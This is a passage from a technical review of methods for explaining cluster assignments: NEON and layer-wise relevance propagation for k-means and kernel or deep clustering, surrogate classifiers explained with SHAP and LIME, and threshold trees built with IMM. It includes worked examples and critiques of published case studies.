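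The second case, β = 0, concerns how credit is divided among competing clusters. If the margins h(k) are the players, each with a reference value of 0, their minimum stays 0 until every margin has taken its real, positive value. The last margin to do so therefore gets all the credit, and the shares come out equal, as they did for the two features with the reference point (2, 5). NEON with β = 0 gives x the same (8, 8). Setting all the margins to 0 corresponds to a point equally far from every centroid. Three centroids in a plane usually have such a point, but four usually don't.

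Neither proof covers the usual setting of three or more clusters and a positive β. The result (9.0, 7.0) lies between two Shapley answers, (8, 8) and (16, 0), and the main evidence for preferring it is experimental.

### Clusters with curved boundaries

K-means can only draw flat boundaries between clusters, so it can't separate a ring of points from a blob in the middle. Kernel k-means can do this because it uses a similarity function, called a kernel, to map the data into a space with many more dimensions, and runs k-means there. A flat boundary in that space can be curved in the original feature space. The usual kernel is the Gaussian, exp(−γ‖x − u‖²), where γ sets how quickly the similarity falls with distance.

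Applying NEON directly would give contributions for the dimensions of the new space, which mean nothing to the user. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore measure the distance from x to a cluster by a soft minimum of the squared distances to its members:

−(1/γ) · log( average over the members u of exp(−γ‖x − u‖²) ).

When γ is large, this is close to the squared distance to the nearest member. It is also an increasing function of the distance to the cluster's centroid in the kernel space, but the function can differ between clusters. The network reproduces the new rule exactly. Because of the differences between clusters, however, the rule exactly matches ordinary kernel k-means only if all the centroids have the same length in that space, which roughly means that the clusters are equally spread out.

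The network has four layers. The first is linear, with one neuron comparing each member of the point's own cluster with each member of a competing cluster. Three pooling layers then combine the results, first over the members of the point's own cluster, then over the members of each competitor, and finally over the competitors. The propagation rules are the same as before, except that an extra factor reduces the relevance of weakly active neurons, so the contributions no longer add up exactly to f(c).

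The network is large because it compares pairs of representative points, called support vectors. With 20 clusters and 10 support vectors in each, explaining one assignment takes 10 × 10 × 19 = 1,900 linear neurons, while the assignment itself takes only 200 distances. With 1,000 support vectors per cluster, it takes 19 million neurons, compared with 20,000 distances. Kauffmann and colleagues recommend using about 10 support vectors per cluster, or skipping the parts of the network that hardly affect the pooling. Explaining an ordinary k-means assignment takes little computation, since the work grows only with the number of clusters times the number of features.

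### Deep clustering

Clustering images by their raw pixels works poorly because two pictures of a dog may have few pixel values in common. Deep clustering runs each image through a neural network and clusters the activations, which are the values the network's neurons produce. NEON adds its two layers on top of this network. The relevance passes first to the activations and then to the pixels, using LRP rules designed for image networks.

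Some deep clustering methods, including SCAN, which groups images without labels, compute soft assignments from dot products. When these methods are rewritten as neural networks, the linear neurons have weights μ(c) − μ(k), and f(c) is the log of the ratio of cluster c's probability to that of the next most likely cluster. Another common family, based on the t-distribution, can't be rewritten exactly as a network of this kind, although it approaches ordinary k-means when the clusters are far apart.

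Kauffmann and colleagues used the deep version to study VGG-16, an image classifier with five blocks of layers. They ran k-means with eight clusters on the activations at different locations in one image and traced each cluster back to the pixels. For Coolidge's 1894 painting of dogs playing poker, the clusters after the third block corresponded to the green background, the fur and edges in various directions. After the fifth block, separate clusters covered the dogs, the lamp and a painting on the wall.

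They also measured how well such heatmaps match the outlines of objects in the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs. NEON matched better than the alternatives at every block except the fifth, where a variant of NetDissect, a method that learns from labelled concepts, did better. The result is evidence that VGG-16's activations group pixels roughly by object. It is weaker evidence that the heatmaps reflect the cluster assignments, since a faithful explanation of a cluster that doesn't follow an object would score badly.

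### DBSCAN and hierarchical clustering

The journal version also covers DBSCAN and hierarchical clustering, though only indirectly. The method takes cluster labels from DBSCAN, agglomerative clustering or even a human expert, and adjusts the parameters of the four-layer kernel network, without changing its structure, until its boundaries match the labels. NEON then explains the fitted network.

The fitted network is a surrogate model, so it lacks the exact equivalence that k-means offers. Kauffmann and colleagues argue that it is still safer than a generic classifier. DBSCAN and agglomerative clustering, like a kernel model, depend on distances between individual points, so the kernel model should need little adjustment and is less likely to reach the same labels for different reasons. A generic classifier could introduce a Clever Hans effect that the clustering doesn't have, or hide one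 that it does.

The argument is plausible for compact clusters, but it has gaps for DBSCAN. The kernel network represents only distances to support vectors, not chains of core points. In the earlier example of five points on a line, its explanation for the point at 3 would refer to nearby members and leave out what joins them to the rest. The network also puts every point in some cluster, so the noise point at 6 would need separate treatment. The paper reports no benchmark results for DBSCAN or hierarchical clustering, so the approach remains untested on both.

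### The newsgroups case

The 20 Newsgroups dataset contains messages posted to 20 internet discussion groups in the mid-1990s. Kauffmann and colleagues represented each word's meaning as a list of 300 numbers, averaged the lists for each message, and clustered the averages with kernel k-means. They used the true newsgroups as the starting clusters and let the algorithm move messages between them until it converged.

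They compared the clusters with the newsgroups using the adjusted Rand index, which checks for every pair of messages whether the two groupings agree on putting them together. It is 100% for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. The clustering scored 32%. That is not far below the 45% the same model reached when they kept the messages assigned to their true newsgroups during training, though 32% looks like a failure by itself.

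NEON's contributions for the 300 numbers would be unreadable. But each message is represented by the average of its word vectors, and the network's first layer is linear, so the two steps combine into one linear layer that takes the words as input. Summing the contributions for each word gives it a single score, which the program can show by highlighting the text.

One cluster contains a message from a Windows newsgroup about Ghostscript, a program for displaying documents, and a message from a for-sale newsgroup about the DOS and Windows versions of some software. The index counts this pair as an error because the messages come from different newsgroups. In both, the highlighted words are "version" and related words such as "DOS" and "windows", and the grouping makes sense. Another cluster joins a message from a space newsgroup about Mercury's orbit with one from an atheism newsgroup that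 mentions atoms. The highlighted words include "Einstein" and "atoms".

Kauffmann and colleagues see both pairs as meaningful groupings that the index penalises. The software pair is convincing, but the physics pair is less so, because the atheism message mentions atoms only to argue that morals, unlike atoms, can't be observed. The highlighting explains how that message got into the cluster, but a person sorting messages by topic would probably call the assignment a mistake. We also can't tell from four selected messages how many of the other disagreements are harmless. The case does show that feature contributions can help check whether a low score comes from bad clusters or from labels that divide the data differently.

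### The feature-adding test

To compare NEON with other methods, Kauffmann and colleagues adapted a test called pixel-flipping, which was originally for image classifiers. The original test changes the pixels of an image, starting with the most relevant, and records how quickly the prediction changes. The version for clusters adds features instead:

1. Start from a point with no known features.
2. Reveal the real value of the feature with the highest contribution, then the next highest, and so on.
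3. After each step, fill in the missing features with plausible values, drawn from a model of the data that takes the known features into account.
4. Record 1 if the filled-in point falls in the original cluster and 0 if it doesn't.
5. Average these results over all the steps and multiply by 100.

A high score means a few top-ranked features are enough to put the point back in its cluster. For deep clustering, the features are 256 groups of activations in the middle of the network, and the missing ones are set to zero.

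The comparison included two general methods. Integrated gradients adds up how sensitive the output is to each feature along a straight line from the origin to the point. Prediction difference analysis removes one feature at a time and measures the effect. The comparison also included simple baselines, such as random scores and the square of each feature's value. NEON scored highest in 14 of the 16 combinations of data and model.

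| Data and clustering | NEON | Best rival | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, 6 k-means clusters | 87.23 | 85.87 (integrated gradients) | 78.36 |
| Sales, 6 kernel clusters | 87.21 | 87.28 (squared features) | 82.30 |
| Newsgroups, 20 kernel clusters | 54.50 | 51.55 (prediction difference) | 40.07 |
| STL-10 images, 10 SCAN clusters | 85.76 | 75.69 (prediction difference) | 58.66 |
| STL-10 images, 100 SCAN clusters | 55.38 | 49.02 (squared features) | 38.72 |
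| STL-10 images, 1,000 SCAN clusters | 23.40 | 32.45 (squared features) | 22.98 |

NEON beat nearest-centroid analysis on all five k-means datasets, by 1.7 to 4.0 points. On the wine data, the two methods tied with two clusters, and NEON pulled ahead as the number of clusters grew. The formulas predict this, because with two clusters there is only one competing cluster and the two methods give identical contributions.

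The gains are modest on the small datasets and much larger on the images with 10 or 100 clusters. With 1,000 SCAN clusters, NEON did barely better than a random order. Kauffmann and colleagues report that increasing an LRP parameter for the image layers makes NEON the best method again. But this means choosing the parameter by the test score itself, and a user with new data wouldn't have known to change it.

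The squared-features baseline ignores the clusters completely. The data are standardised, so on the non-image datasets it ranks features by how unusual their values are. Yet it beat NEON on the sales data and nearly matched it on a census dataset, scoring 95.12 against 95.21. Some of the test score must therefore come from picking unusual values, which tend to place a point in the right region regardless of the clustering.

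A simplified version of the test on the running example shows two further limits. It uses the six points from the SPINEX example as data and fills in a missing feature by copying it from a point whose known feature is within 1 of x's. If the test reveals feature 1 first, five points qualify and four of the filled-in points land in A, for a score of 90. If it reveals feature 2 first, only x and (0, 3) qualify and both filled-in points land in A, for a score of 100.

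NEON and nearest-centroid analysis both rank feature 1 first. The test uses only the order of the features, so (9.0, 7.0) and (16, 0) both score 90. The opposite order scores better here because the points with similar values of feature 2 also have the right value of feature 1. The score therefore depends on how well the features predict each other in the data, as well as on which features decided the assignment.

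Kauffmann and colleagues argue that the test also captures, to a reasonable extent, whether an explanation is understandable and sufficient for its user. The test rewards explanations that need few features, which probably helps readers. But no people took part, so it is still unclear whether NEON's contributions help anyone understand an assignment.

### What has built on NEON

The k-means version takes a few lines to program, and the cluster-explain package includes ready-made code for it. According to cxplain's *Explainers*, the program sets β by the same heuristic as the paper.

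In *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025) extended the method to two kinds of distance-based classifier by rewriting them as neural networks. A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel classifies a point by its weighted similarity to selected training points, and a k-nearest-neighbour classifier takes a majority vote among the closest training points. Both networks start with linear neurons that compare pairs of points from opposite classes, as in kernel k-means, and both keep the original decision boundary exactly.

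NEON always uses the midpoint as its reference point, while the new method also lets the user place the reference point anywhere on the line from the origin (η = 0) to the midpoint (η = 1). Intermediate values of η gave the most accurate explanations, but they make the result depend on where the origin is. If we applied the same idea to x with η = 0.8, the reference point for C would move from (0, 5) to (0, 4), which is x itself, so the comparison with C would contribute nothing.

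Their other improvement concerns cost. The sum over pairs of points splits into two separate sums, so the cost grows in proportion to the number of support vectors and not to its square. An explanation costs about as much as classifying the point twice. The same algebra works for kernel k-means. The factor that reduces weak neurons cancels the denominator of the midpoint rule, and the comparison with a competing cluster then becomes, for each feature,

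(weighted average of (xᵢ − uᵢ)² over the competitor's support vectors) − (the same average over the point's own cluster),

where the weight of each support vector u is proportional to exp(−γ‖x − u‖²). No pairs remain, so there is no need to limit clusters to about 10 support vectors on grounds of cost.

Bley and colleagues tested their explanations by removing features in order of relevance and recording when the classification flips. The score runs from −1 to 1, and lower is better. Across 11 datasets, their method was best or second best on eight for support vector machines, and beat both rivals on nine for nearest-neighbour classifiers. On chest X-rays classified by nearest neighbours, it scored 0.189, against 0.850 for SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling. On a dataset of car ratings, SHAP scored better for both classifiers, with 0.023 against 0.058 for the support vector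 machine. Rewriting the support vector machine as a network improved a simple gradient-based explanation even before they added the LRP rules. This supports the two-step design, though for classifiers rather than clusters.

In *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable*, Naumann, Kauffmann and Montavon (2025) applied the approach to the difference between two whole datasets. The Wasserstein distance measures how far one would have to move the points of one dataset to turn it into the other. Their network computes the distances between pairs of points, then combines them using the best matching between the datasets as fixed weights. Propagation divides the total among pairs of points and then among features, and the contributions again add up to the distance. The method doesn't explain the matching, which the program computes beforehand.

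The 2026 framework of Xiong and colleagues, which applies to LRP in general, assigns relevance to paths through a network, with one neuron from each layer, and scales the total to 1 so that amounts from different layers are comparable. They tested it on VGG-16 and not on clusterings, but it covers any propagation rule that conserves relevance, which includes NEON for k-means. In the k-means network, each path runs from a feature through a competing cluster to the output. For x, 0.56 of the relevance runs from feature 1 through B and 0.44 from feature 2 through C. Reporting the paths would show which competing cluster each feature counts against, which the totals (9.0, 7.0) do not.

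## Training a classifier on the cluster labels and explaining the classifier

NEON can explain k-means exactly, because k-means can be rewritten as a small neural network. Most analysts who want feature contributions instead train a classifier to predict the cluster labels from the features, then explain the classifier with SHAP or LIME. Both programs need only a model's outputs, so this method works with any clustering algorithm. However, the classifier is a surrogate model and may work quite differently from the clustering algorithm. NEON's kernel network for DBSCAN is also a surrogate, but it at least uses distances between points, as DBSCAN does.

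### The recipe

1. Cluster the data and keep each point's cluster number.
2. Treat the numbers as class labels and train a classifier to predict them from the features, holding back some of the points.
3. Measure how often the classifier gives the held-back points the same label as the clustering did.
4. Run SHAP or LIME on the classifier for each point of interest.

The classifier is often a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, or XGBoost, which adds up many small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. Some analysts train one classifier for all the clusters, and others train one per cluster to separate it from the rest. *Beyond Feature Importance* (2026) describes the one-per-cluster version with a random forest and permutation importance, a global score that measures how much accuracy drops when one feature's values are shuffled. Such a score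 shows which features are influential but not which combinations of values mark a cluster. SHAP and LIME score features for a single point.

### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. To explain a model f at a point x, LIME generates random variations z of x, records f(z) for each, and fits a simple linear model g to the results. Variations close to x count more. The fit minimises

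Σ exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) · (f(z) − g(z))²,

where D is a distance, σ sets how quickly the weight falls, and g may use only a few features. The coefficients of g are the explanation. In one test, a classifier sorted messages about Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that for one message it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject.

The function f can return a probability or a yes-or-no answer, so LIME can use the k-means assignment rule as f, without a classifier. In the running example, k-means assigns a point to A if feature 1 is below 2 and feature 2 is below 5, so f is 1 in that region and 0 elsewhere. Suppose that, after weighting, the variations of x = (0, 4) follow a normal distribution around x with standard deviation s in each feature. The best slope for a feature is then its covariance with f divided by s².

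| s | Slope, feature 1 | Slope, feature 2 | Value of g at x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.0003 | −0.108 | 0.98 |
| 1 | −0.045 | −0.236 | 0.82 |
| 4 | −0.053 | −0.067 | 0.41 |

The slopes are negative because raising either feature makes A less likely. With a small s, feature 2 gets nearly all the weight, because x is 1 unit from the boundary with C and 2 units from the boundary with B. NEON and nearest-centroid analysis rank feature 1 first because they measure margins in squared distance. With s = 4, the slopes are nearly equal, but the linear model no longer fits at x. It gives x a score of 0.41 for membership in A, although x is in A.

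### How SHAP works

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on Shapley values. To explain the model's output for a point x, SHAP gives each set of features S a score v(S), which is the model's average output when those features have x's values and the others vary. The features' contributions add up to the difference between the model's output for x and its average output. Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given v, Shapley values are the only contributions that add up in this way, give a missing feature zero, and never fall when the model changes so that the feature adds more.

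They also showed that a regression like LIME's gives exactly the Shapley values if a sample that keeps s of x's d features has the weight

(d − 1) / (C(d, s) · s · (d − s)),

where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of d. LIME's own weights are a rule of thumb and don't have this property.

The average in v(S) should cover only realistic combinations of values, but such an average is hard to estimate. Programs therefore often treat the features as independent and fill in the missing values from other data points. Clustered data usually violate this assumption, because a cluster is a group of values that tend to occur together.

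*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced Tree SHAP, a much faster method for models made of decision trees. At a split on a known feature, it follows x's branch. At a split on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training points in each. It goes down each tree once, tracking how many feature subsets of each size reach each leaf, so it doesn't have to repeat the process for all 2^d subsets. It explained a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features in 0.08 seconds, so combining XGBoost with SHAP takes little compute.

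This example uses the six points from the SPINEX section, four of which are in A. A tree splits them on feature 1 at 2, then splits the points below 2 on feature 2 at 5. It outputs 1 for A and 0 otherwise.

| Known features of x | Calculation | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 6 points are in A | 0.67 |
| Feature 1 | 4 of the 5 points below 2 are in A | 0.80 |
| Feature 2 | 5 of 6 points take the branch that leads x to A | 0.83 |
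| Both | x is in A | 1 |

Feature 1 adds 0.13 if it comes first and 0.17 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.15. Feature 2's is 0.18, and the two values sum to 0.33, the difference between 1 and 0.67.

### EXPLAIN-IT and encrypted video traffic

*EXPLAIN-IT* (Morichetta, Casas and Mellia, 2020) applies this method to YouTube traffic. Encryption hides the video from network operators, so they have to infer its quality from the size and timing of the data packets. The dataset has 10,654 video sessions with 477 features each. The researchers looked for three clusters because they expected low, standard and high definition. They used agglomerative clustering with Ward's rule, which merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the spread within clusters. The silhouette score was 0.38.

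They then trained a support vector machine on the cluster labels. Its F-scores, which combine the share of a cluster's points that the classifier finds with the share of its assignments to that cluster that are correct, were close to or above 90% for all three clusters. The classifier therefore modelled the clusters well, but the clusters themselves matched the real video quality poorly, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.10.

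For each session, LIME drew 100 random variations. For a session in the cluster of mostly high-definition video, the top feature was an upload of more than 10,470 bytes in the second one-second interval, with a weight of 0.100. The next, with a weight of 0.090, was a measure of downloaded packet length above 1,380 bytes, and the tenth still had a weight of 0.037. These features plausibly indicate a fast connection, but 100 samples are very few for choosing among 477 features. Morichetta and colleagues acknowledge that the random variations can be meaningless and that the explanations are likely to change, especially with many features.

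They preferred a classifier to a direct comparison of distances because the explanation would otherwise depend on the choice of distance. This is a weak reason, because Ward's rule uses Euclidean distance, so that choice already helps determine which cluster a session is in. They also note that the support vector machine introduces its own bias, and they were considering explaining the clustering directly.

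### Patients with an injured aorta

Jenkins, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Physiologic phenotypes in blunt thoracic aortic injury*, used the recipe with SHAP on 1,375 patients whose aorta, the body's main artery, had been injured by a blow to the chest. They ran k-means with three clusters on eleven measurements taken at admission, including blood pressure, heart rate, lactate (which rises when tissues lack oxygen) and the Glasgow Coma Score, which runs from 3 for deep coma to 15 for fully awake. Among the 1,083 patients with enough data, the in-hospital death rate was 7.2% in the cluster they named "Stable", 18.9% in "Shock" and 18.1% in "Neurologically Compromised".

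An XGBoost classifier reproduced the k-means label for 91.7% of the held-back patients. The average size of the SHAP contributions was 1.16 for systolic blood pressure, 0.87 for lactate and 0.85 for heart rate, but only 0.14 for the coma score. The ranking was fairly stable across 200 refits of the classifier on resampled data.

The coma score has a low SHAP value, even though the "Neurologically Compromised" cluster is named after it. Jenkins and colleagues explain that the score distinguishes only that cluster and that the patients in it have a mixture of problems. Their table suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the score hardly separates that cluster from the "Shock" cluster. In both, the median score is 14 and the middle half of the patients ranges from 3 to 15. The low SHAP value therefore exposed a real problem, since the cluster's name is probably misleading.

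But the study didn't need a surrogate to find it. K-means assigns each patient to the nearest of three centroids, so nearest-centroid analysis or NEON would have given exact contributions. This matters most for the roughly one patient in twelve whose cluster XGBoost got wrong, because SHAP then explains a classifier that disagrees with the assignment.

### The reference point decides which feature gets the credit

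Let f again be the function that is 1 if k-means assigns a point to A and 0 otherwise. With B's centroid (4, 0) as the reference point, f starts at 0. Replacing feature 1 with x's value gives (0, 0), which is in A, so f rises to 1. Replacing only feature 2 gives (4, 4), which is still in B. In either order, f changes only when feature 1 is replaced, so the Shapley values are (1, 0). With C's centroid (0, 10) as the reference point, feature 1 already has x's value, so replacing it changes nothing. Replacing feature 2 gives x itself and raises f to 1, so the Shapley values are (0, 1).

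| Reference | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B's centroid | 1 | 0 |
| C's centroid | 0 | 1 |
| A's centroid | 0 | 0 |
| Average over the six data points | 0.08 | 0.25 |

With A's own centroid as the reference, neither feature gets any credit because f is already 1 there. That centroid happens to be the all-zeros point, a common default reference. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, show how arbitrary this default can be. In their example, the contribution of being male is 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if women are coded as 0, although the two models are equivalent.

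Because no single reference is neutral, programs often average the Shapley values over many data points used as references. In the running example, the four members of A each contribute (0, 0) to the average, (0, 9) contributes (0, 1), and (5, 6) contributes (½, ½) because x's values for both features are needed to reach A. The average therefore depends on the size of the competing clusters. If the data had many more points near B's centroid, feature 1 would have the larger average, even if x and the centroids stayed the same.

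The tree in the Tree SHAP example computes the same f, and Tree SHAP gave (0.15, 0.18) from the same six points. This differs from (0.08, 0.25) only because the two methods fill in a missing feature differently. Tree SHAP weights each branch by its share of the points, while the average copies values from whole data points. A study that reports SHAP values for clusters should therefore name the version of SHAP as well as the reference data.

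### The right labels for different reasons

A classifier can match every label and still give the wrong explanation. For example, a tree with a single split, on feature 2 at 5, separates A from the rest without error, because the four of the six points below 5 are the members of A and the two above are not. A standard tree-growing program would stop at this split. Tree SHAP then gives x contributions of (0, 0.33), with nothing for feature 1, although feature 1 keeps x out of B. Held-back data would reveal the mistake only if they included points such as (4, 1), which k-means puts in B and the tree puts in A.

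With real data, classifiers that are about equally accurate can also rely on different features. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) trained 10,000 logistic regressions, with varying penalties on large weights, to tell tumours from normal tissue by their gene activity. The most and least strongly penalised models differed in mean accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but they ranked different genes highest. The gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 in 73 of 100 data splits for strongly penalised models and in none for weakly penalised ones. The labels were real diagnoses, but the same can happen with cluster labels, because a classifier's rate of agreement with the labels doesn't determine which of several correlated features it uses.

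Sometimes the surrogate is trained on different inputs from those used for clustering. Meza-Fuentes, Delgado and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning-based identification of efficient and restrictive physiological subphenotypes*, studied 224 patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung failure. They clustered the patients on principal components with a Gaussian mixture model, but trained XGBoost on a selection of the original measurements. A measurement dropped in the selection can't receive credit, even if it helped to form the clusters. The classifier separated the two clusters well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but this doesn't show that it separates them on the same basis as the mixture model.

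For k-means, multinomial logistic regression is a better surrogate than a tree. It gives each class a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and picks the class with the largest total. K-means does the same, because the ‖x‖² terms cancel when squared distances to the centroids are compared, as they do in NEON, leaving a total of 2μ(k)·x − ‖μ(k)‖² for each cluster. Logistic regression can therefore reproduce any k-means clustering exactly, whereas trees have to approximate slanted boundaries with steps.

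Yu and Chiu (2026), in *An Explainable Unsupervised-to-Supervised Machine Learning Framework for Dietary Pattern Discovery*, found this ordering when they ran k-means with four clusters on the diets of 2,146 British adults and trained three classifiers on the labels. Logistic regression had an average F-score of 0.963, against 0.920 for XGBoost and 0.887 for a random forest. They took this as a sign that roughly linear combinations of dietary features separate the clusters. But k-means always produces clusters that can be separated this way, so the result mostly reflects the choice of algorithm.

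### Perturbed points that lie far from the data

SHAP and LIME both evaluate the classifier on artificial points. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) tested how realistic such points are, using census records with five numerical features, including capital gains and capital losses. Adding random normal noise to real records produced impossible values, mostly negative gains or losses, in 72.9% of cases. The rate was 73.2% when the noise preserved the correlations between features. For a person with no gains or losses, the noise has an even chance of making each value negative, so at least one becomes negative 75% of the time. Resampling from the 150 most similar real records produced no impossible values.

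Burger then ran LIME's own sampler on six census features, excluding capital gains and losses. Only 0.2% of the points it generated were impossible, but a detector of unusual records flagged 35.9% of them, compared with 10.1% of real records. In 90% of cases, the top feature differed from the one obtained with resampled real records. The linear models also matched the classifier less well, with a mean squared error of 0.017 against 0.006.

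Shuffling each feature separately among similar records, a milder change, altered the top feature in 16% to 20% of cases but left the error almost unchanged, so a good fit doesn't guarantee a stable explanation. Even drawing a fresh sample from the same records changed the top feature in 8% of cases.

The average fit can also look good when the fit near the point itself is poor. In another of Burger's experiments, on points near a classifier's boundary, the squared error was 0.109 close to the point but 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood, and only 4.3% of the samples were close. This matters for cluster assignments because people often ask about points near a boundary.

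Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, argue that an explanation of how a model behaves on real data should use only real data. For each feature, their method, DFAX, compares how common the point's value is in its own class with how common it is in all the other classes. DFAX needs only the data and the labels, so an analyst could apply it to cluster labels without training a classifier or generating artificial points. But it would also credit a feature that the clustering never used if that feature happened to differ between the clusters.

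### How clusters differ from the classes of a supervised model

SHAP and LIME were designed for supervised models, which learn from labels that exist independently of the model. Clusters differ from such classes in several ways. Training a classifier on the cluster labels removes some of these differences but hides others.

Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so cluster 2 in one run may be cluster 0 in the next. This doesn't matter within a single run, because the classifier uses the numbers only as names and its explanations don't depend on them. An analyst comparing feature contributions between runs has to match the clusters first.

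**Some algorithms have no rule for assigning new points.** A supervised model can classify any input, but DBSCAN and agglomerative clustering only group the points they are given. In the earlier example of five points on a line, adding points at 4 and 5 would bring the noise point at 6 into the cluster. A new point's assignment can therefore depend on which other points are added with it.

The classifier supplies a rule that is useful for sorting new data, but that rule is not part of the original clustering. The difference is easy to miss when SHAP or LIME evaluates artificial points, because the classifier labels them even though the clustering does not. *GALACTIC* (2026), a method for explaining clusters of time series, also trains a surrogate to label such points, but claims only that the surrogate works close to the data.

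**Distances depend on the scale of the features.** Doubling every value of feature 2 in the running example, including those of the centroids, moves the point (5, 6) from B to C, because its squared distances become 145 to B and 89 to C. Such a change barely affects a tree-based classifier, since each split depends only on the order of the values. If one feature dominates the clusters because of its units, SHAP will correctly show it as important but won't show that the units are the reason. To find that out, the analyst has to rescale the data and cluster again.

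**An assignment depends on the whole dataset.** Adding points to a clustering can change the labels of points already in it, whereas adding patients to a supervised dataset doesn't change the existing patients' diagnoses. If new data moved C's centroid from (0, 10) to (0, 7), x would go to C even though x hadn't changed, because its squared distance to C would be 9, compared with 16 to A. Jenkins and colleagues kept their centroids fixed for the smaller group of 1,083 patients to avoid this kind of drift.

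Training on the labels from one run hides the dependence. Yu and Chiu measured it separately by deriving new centroids from resampled data and reassigning everybody. The adjusted Rand index with the original clusters was 0.68. Refitting the classifier on resampled data, as Jenkins and colleagues did, tests only the classifier if the cluster labels stay the same.

**There is no true label to check against.** A surrogate's accuracy on held-back data measures how well it predicts the clustering algorithm's assignments, whereas an ordinary supervised model's accuracy measures how well it predicts something observed in the world. Jenkins and colleagues say that their classifier doesn't validate the clusters, but they also write that its accuracy shows the clusters to be learnable patterns "rather than artifacts of the clustering algorithm". Accuracy can't rule out artifacts, because a classifier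 could just as easily learn the clusters that k-means produces from a structureless cloud of points.

Training a classifier on cluster labels makes it easier than any other method to mistake reproducible clusters for well-separated ones, because its main measure of success looks like ordinary accuracy. Yu and Chiu avoid this mistake by treating their score of 0.963 only as evidence that a classifier can reproduce the clusters. They also report the clusters' silhouette, which is only 0.07.

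## Describing clusters with short rules and threshold trees

A surrogate model that is simple enough to read doesn't need SHAP or LIME to explain it. Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*, proposed the threshold tree, a decision tree with one leaf for each of the k clusters. Each of its k − 1 internal nodes compares one feature with a threshold and sends the point left or right. A point's explanation is the list of conditions on its path from root to leaf. This list has at most k − 1 entries, however many features the data have.

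The running example needs two cuts:

1. If feature 2 is above 5, the point goes to C.
2. Otherwise, if feature 1 is above 2, it goes to B. If not, it goes to A.

The point x = (0, 4) is in A because its feature 2 is at most 5, which rules out C, and its feature 1 is at most 2, which rules out B.

Both thresholds lie halfway between two centroids, and the tree agrees with k-means on most of the plane. The exception is the border between B and C, which is a slanted line for k-means (feature 2 = 4.2 + 0.4 × feature 1) and a horizontal line for the tree (feature 2 = 5). The point (4, 5.5) lies between the two lines. K-means assigns it to B, whose centroid is at a squared distance of 30.25, while the tree assigns it to C, whose centroid is at 36.25.

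How to interpret this disagreement depends on how the analyst uses the tree. Dasgupta and colleagues intend the tree to replace the k-means clusters. Every explanation is then exact, but some points end up in a slightly worse cluster. If the analyst keeps the k-means clusters and uses the tree only to describe them, the tree is a surrogate model, and its explanation for (4, 5.5) is wrong.

### Choosing the cuts

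Training an ordinary decision tree on the cluster labels produces a threshold tree, but Dasgupta and colleagues show that the resulting clustering can be very poor. Their example has 500 points near (−2, 0), another 500 near (2, 0), and a third cluster of just two points, (−2, v) and (2, v), where v is very large. ID3, a standard tree-growing algorithm, chooses the split that best separates the labels, so it starts by separating the two large groups. This also separates the two distant points. If the tree has only three leaves, at least one distant point has to share a leaf with a large group, and the total distance from points to their cluster centres grows without limit as v increases.

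Their own algorithm, Iterative Mistake Minimization (IMM), chooses cuts differently:

1. Run k-means and label every point with its nearest centroid.
2. Consider every cut that leaves at least one centroid on each side, and count the points that it separates from their own centroid. These are the mistakes.
3. Make the cut with the fewest mistakes, and ignore the separated points when choosing later cuts.
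4. Repeat on both sides until each part contains a single centroid.

In the ID3 example, IMM first cuts off the two distant points, which causes no mistakes. On the six points from the SPINEX example, some possible first cuts score as follows.

| First cut | Centroids it separates | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 at 2 | B from A and C | none |
| Feature 2 at 3 | C from A and B | x and (5, 6) |
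| Feature 2 at 5 | C from A and B | (5, 6) |
| Feature 2 at 6 | C from A and B | none |

IMM would therefore not start with the cut at 5, as the tree above does. It could first split feature 1 at 2 and then separate A from C by splitting feature 2 at 5. The explanation for x would have the same two conditions in the opposite order. But this tree puts every point with feature 1 above 2 in B, including a new point at (3, 10), whose squared distance is 101 to B and only 9 to C. IMM counts mistakes among the existing points and ignores how much each one increases the squared distance, so a tree that makes no mistakes on those points can still assign a new point to a distant cluster.

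### The price of explainability

K-medians works like k-means, but it minimizes the sum of absolute differences instead of the total squared distance and uses medians instead of means. The price of explainability is the worst-case ratio between the objective value of the best threshold tree and that of the best unrestricted clustering. For the single point (4, 5.5), with the centroids held fixed, the ratio is 36.25/30.25, or about 1.2.

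Dasgupta and colleagues proved that IMM increases the k-medians cost by a factor of at most 2H + 1 and the k-means cost by at most 8Hk + 2, where H is the depth of the tree. In their proof, each mistake adds at most roughly the size of the box around the centroids that are still together. IMM chooses the cut with the fewest mistakes, so if its best cut makes many mistakes, every other cut through that box would make at least as many. This can only happen if many points are far from their own centroids, which means the original clustering already had a high cost.

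The depth can be as large as k − 1, so the bounds are of order k for k-medians and k² for k-means. Some data need a tree this deep. If one cluster is a single point at the origin and each of the others is a single point on its own axis, the path to the origin needs a separate condition to rule out each of the other clusters, which makes 19 conditions for 20 clusters.

Later work improved both bounds.

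| | k-medians | k-means |
|---|---|---|
| First upper bound (2020) | order k | order k² |
| Best upper bound | 1 + H(k − 1) | order k · ln ln k |
| Best lower bound | about ln k | order k |

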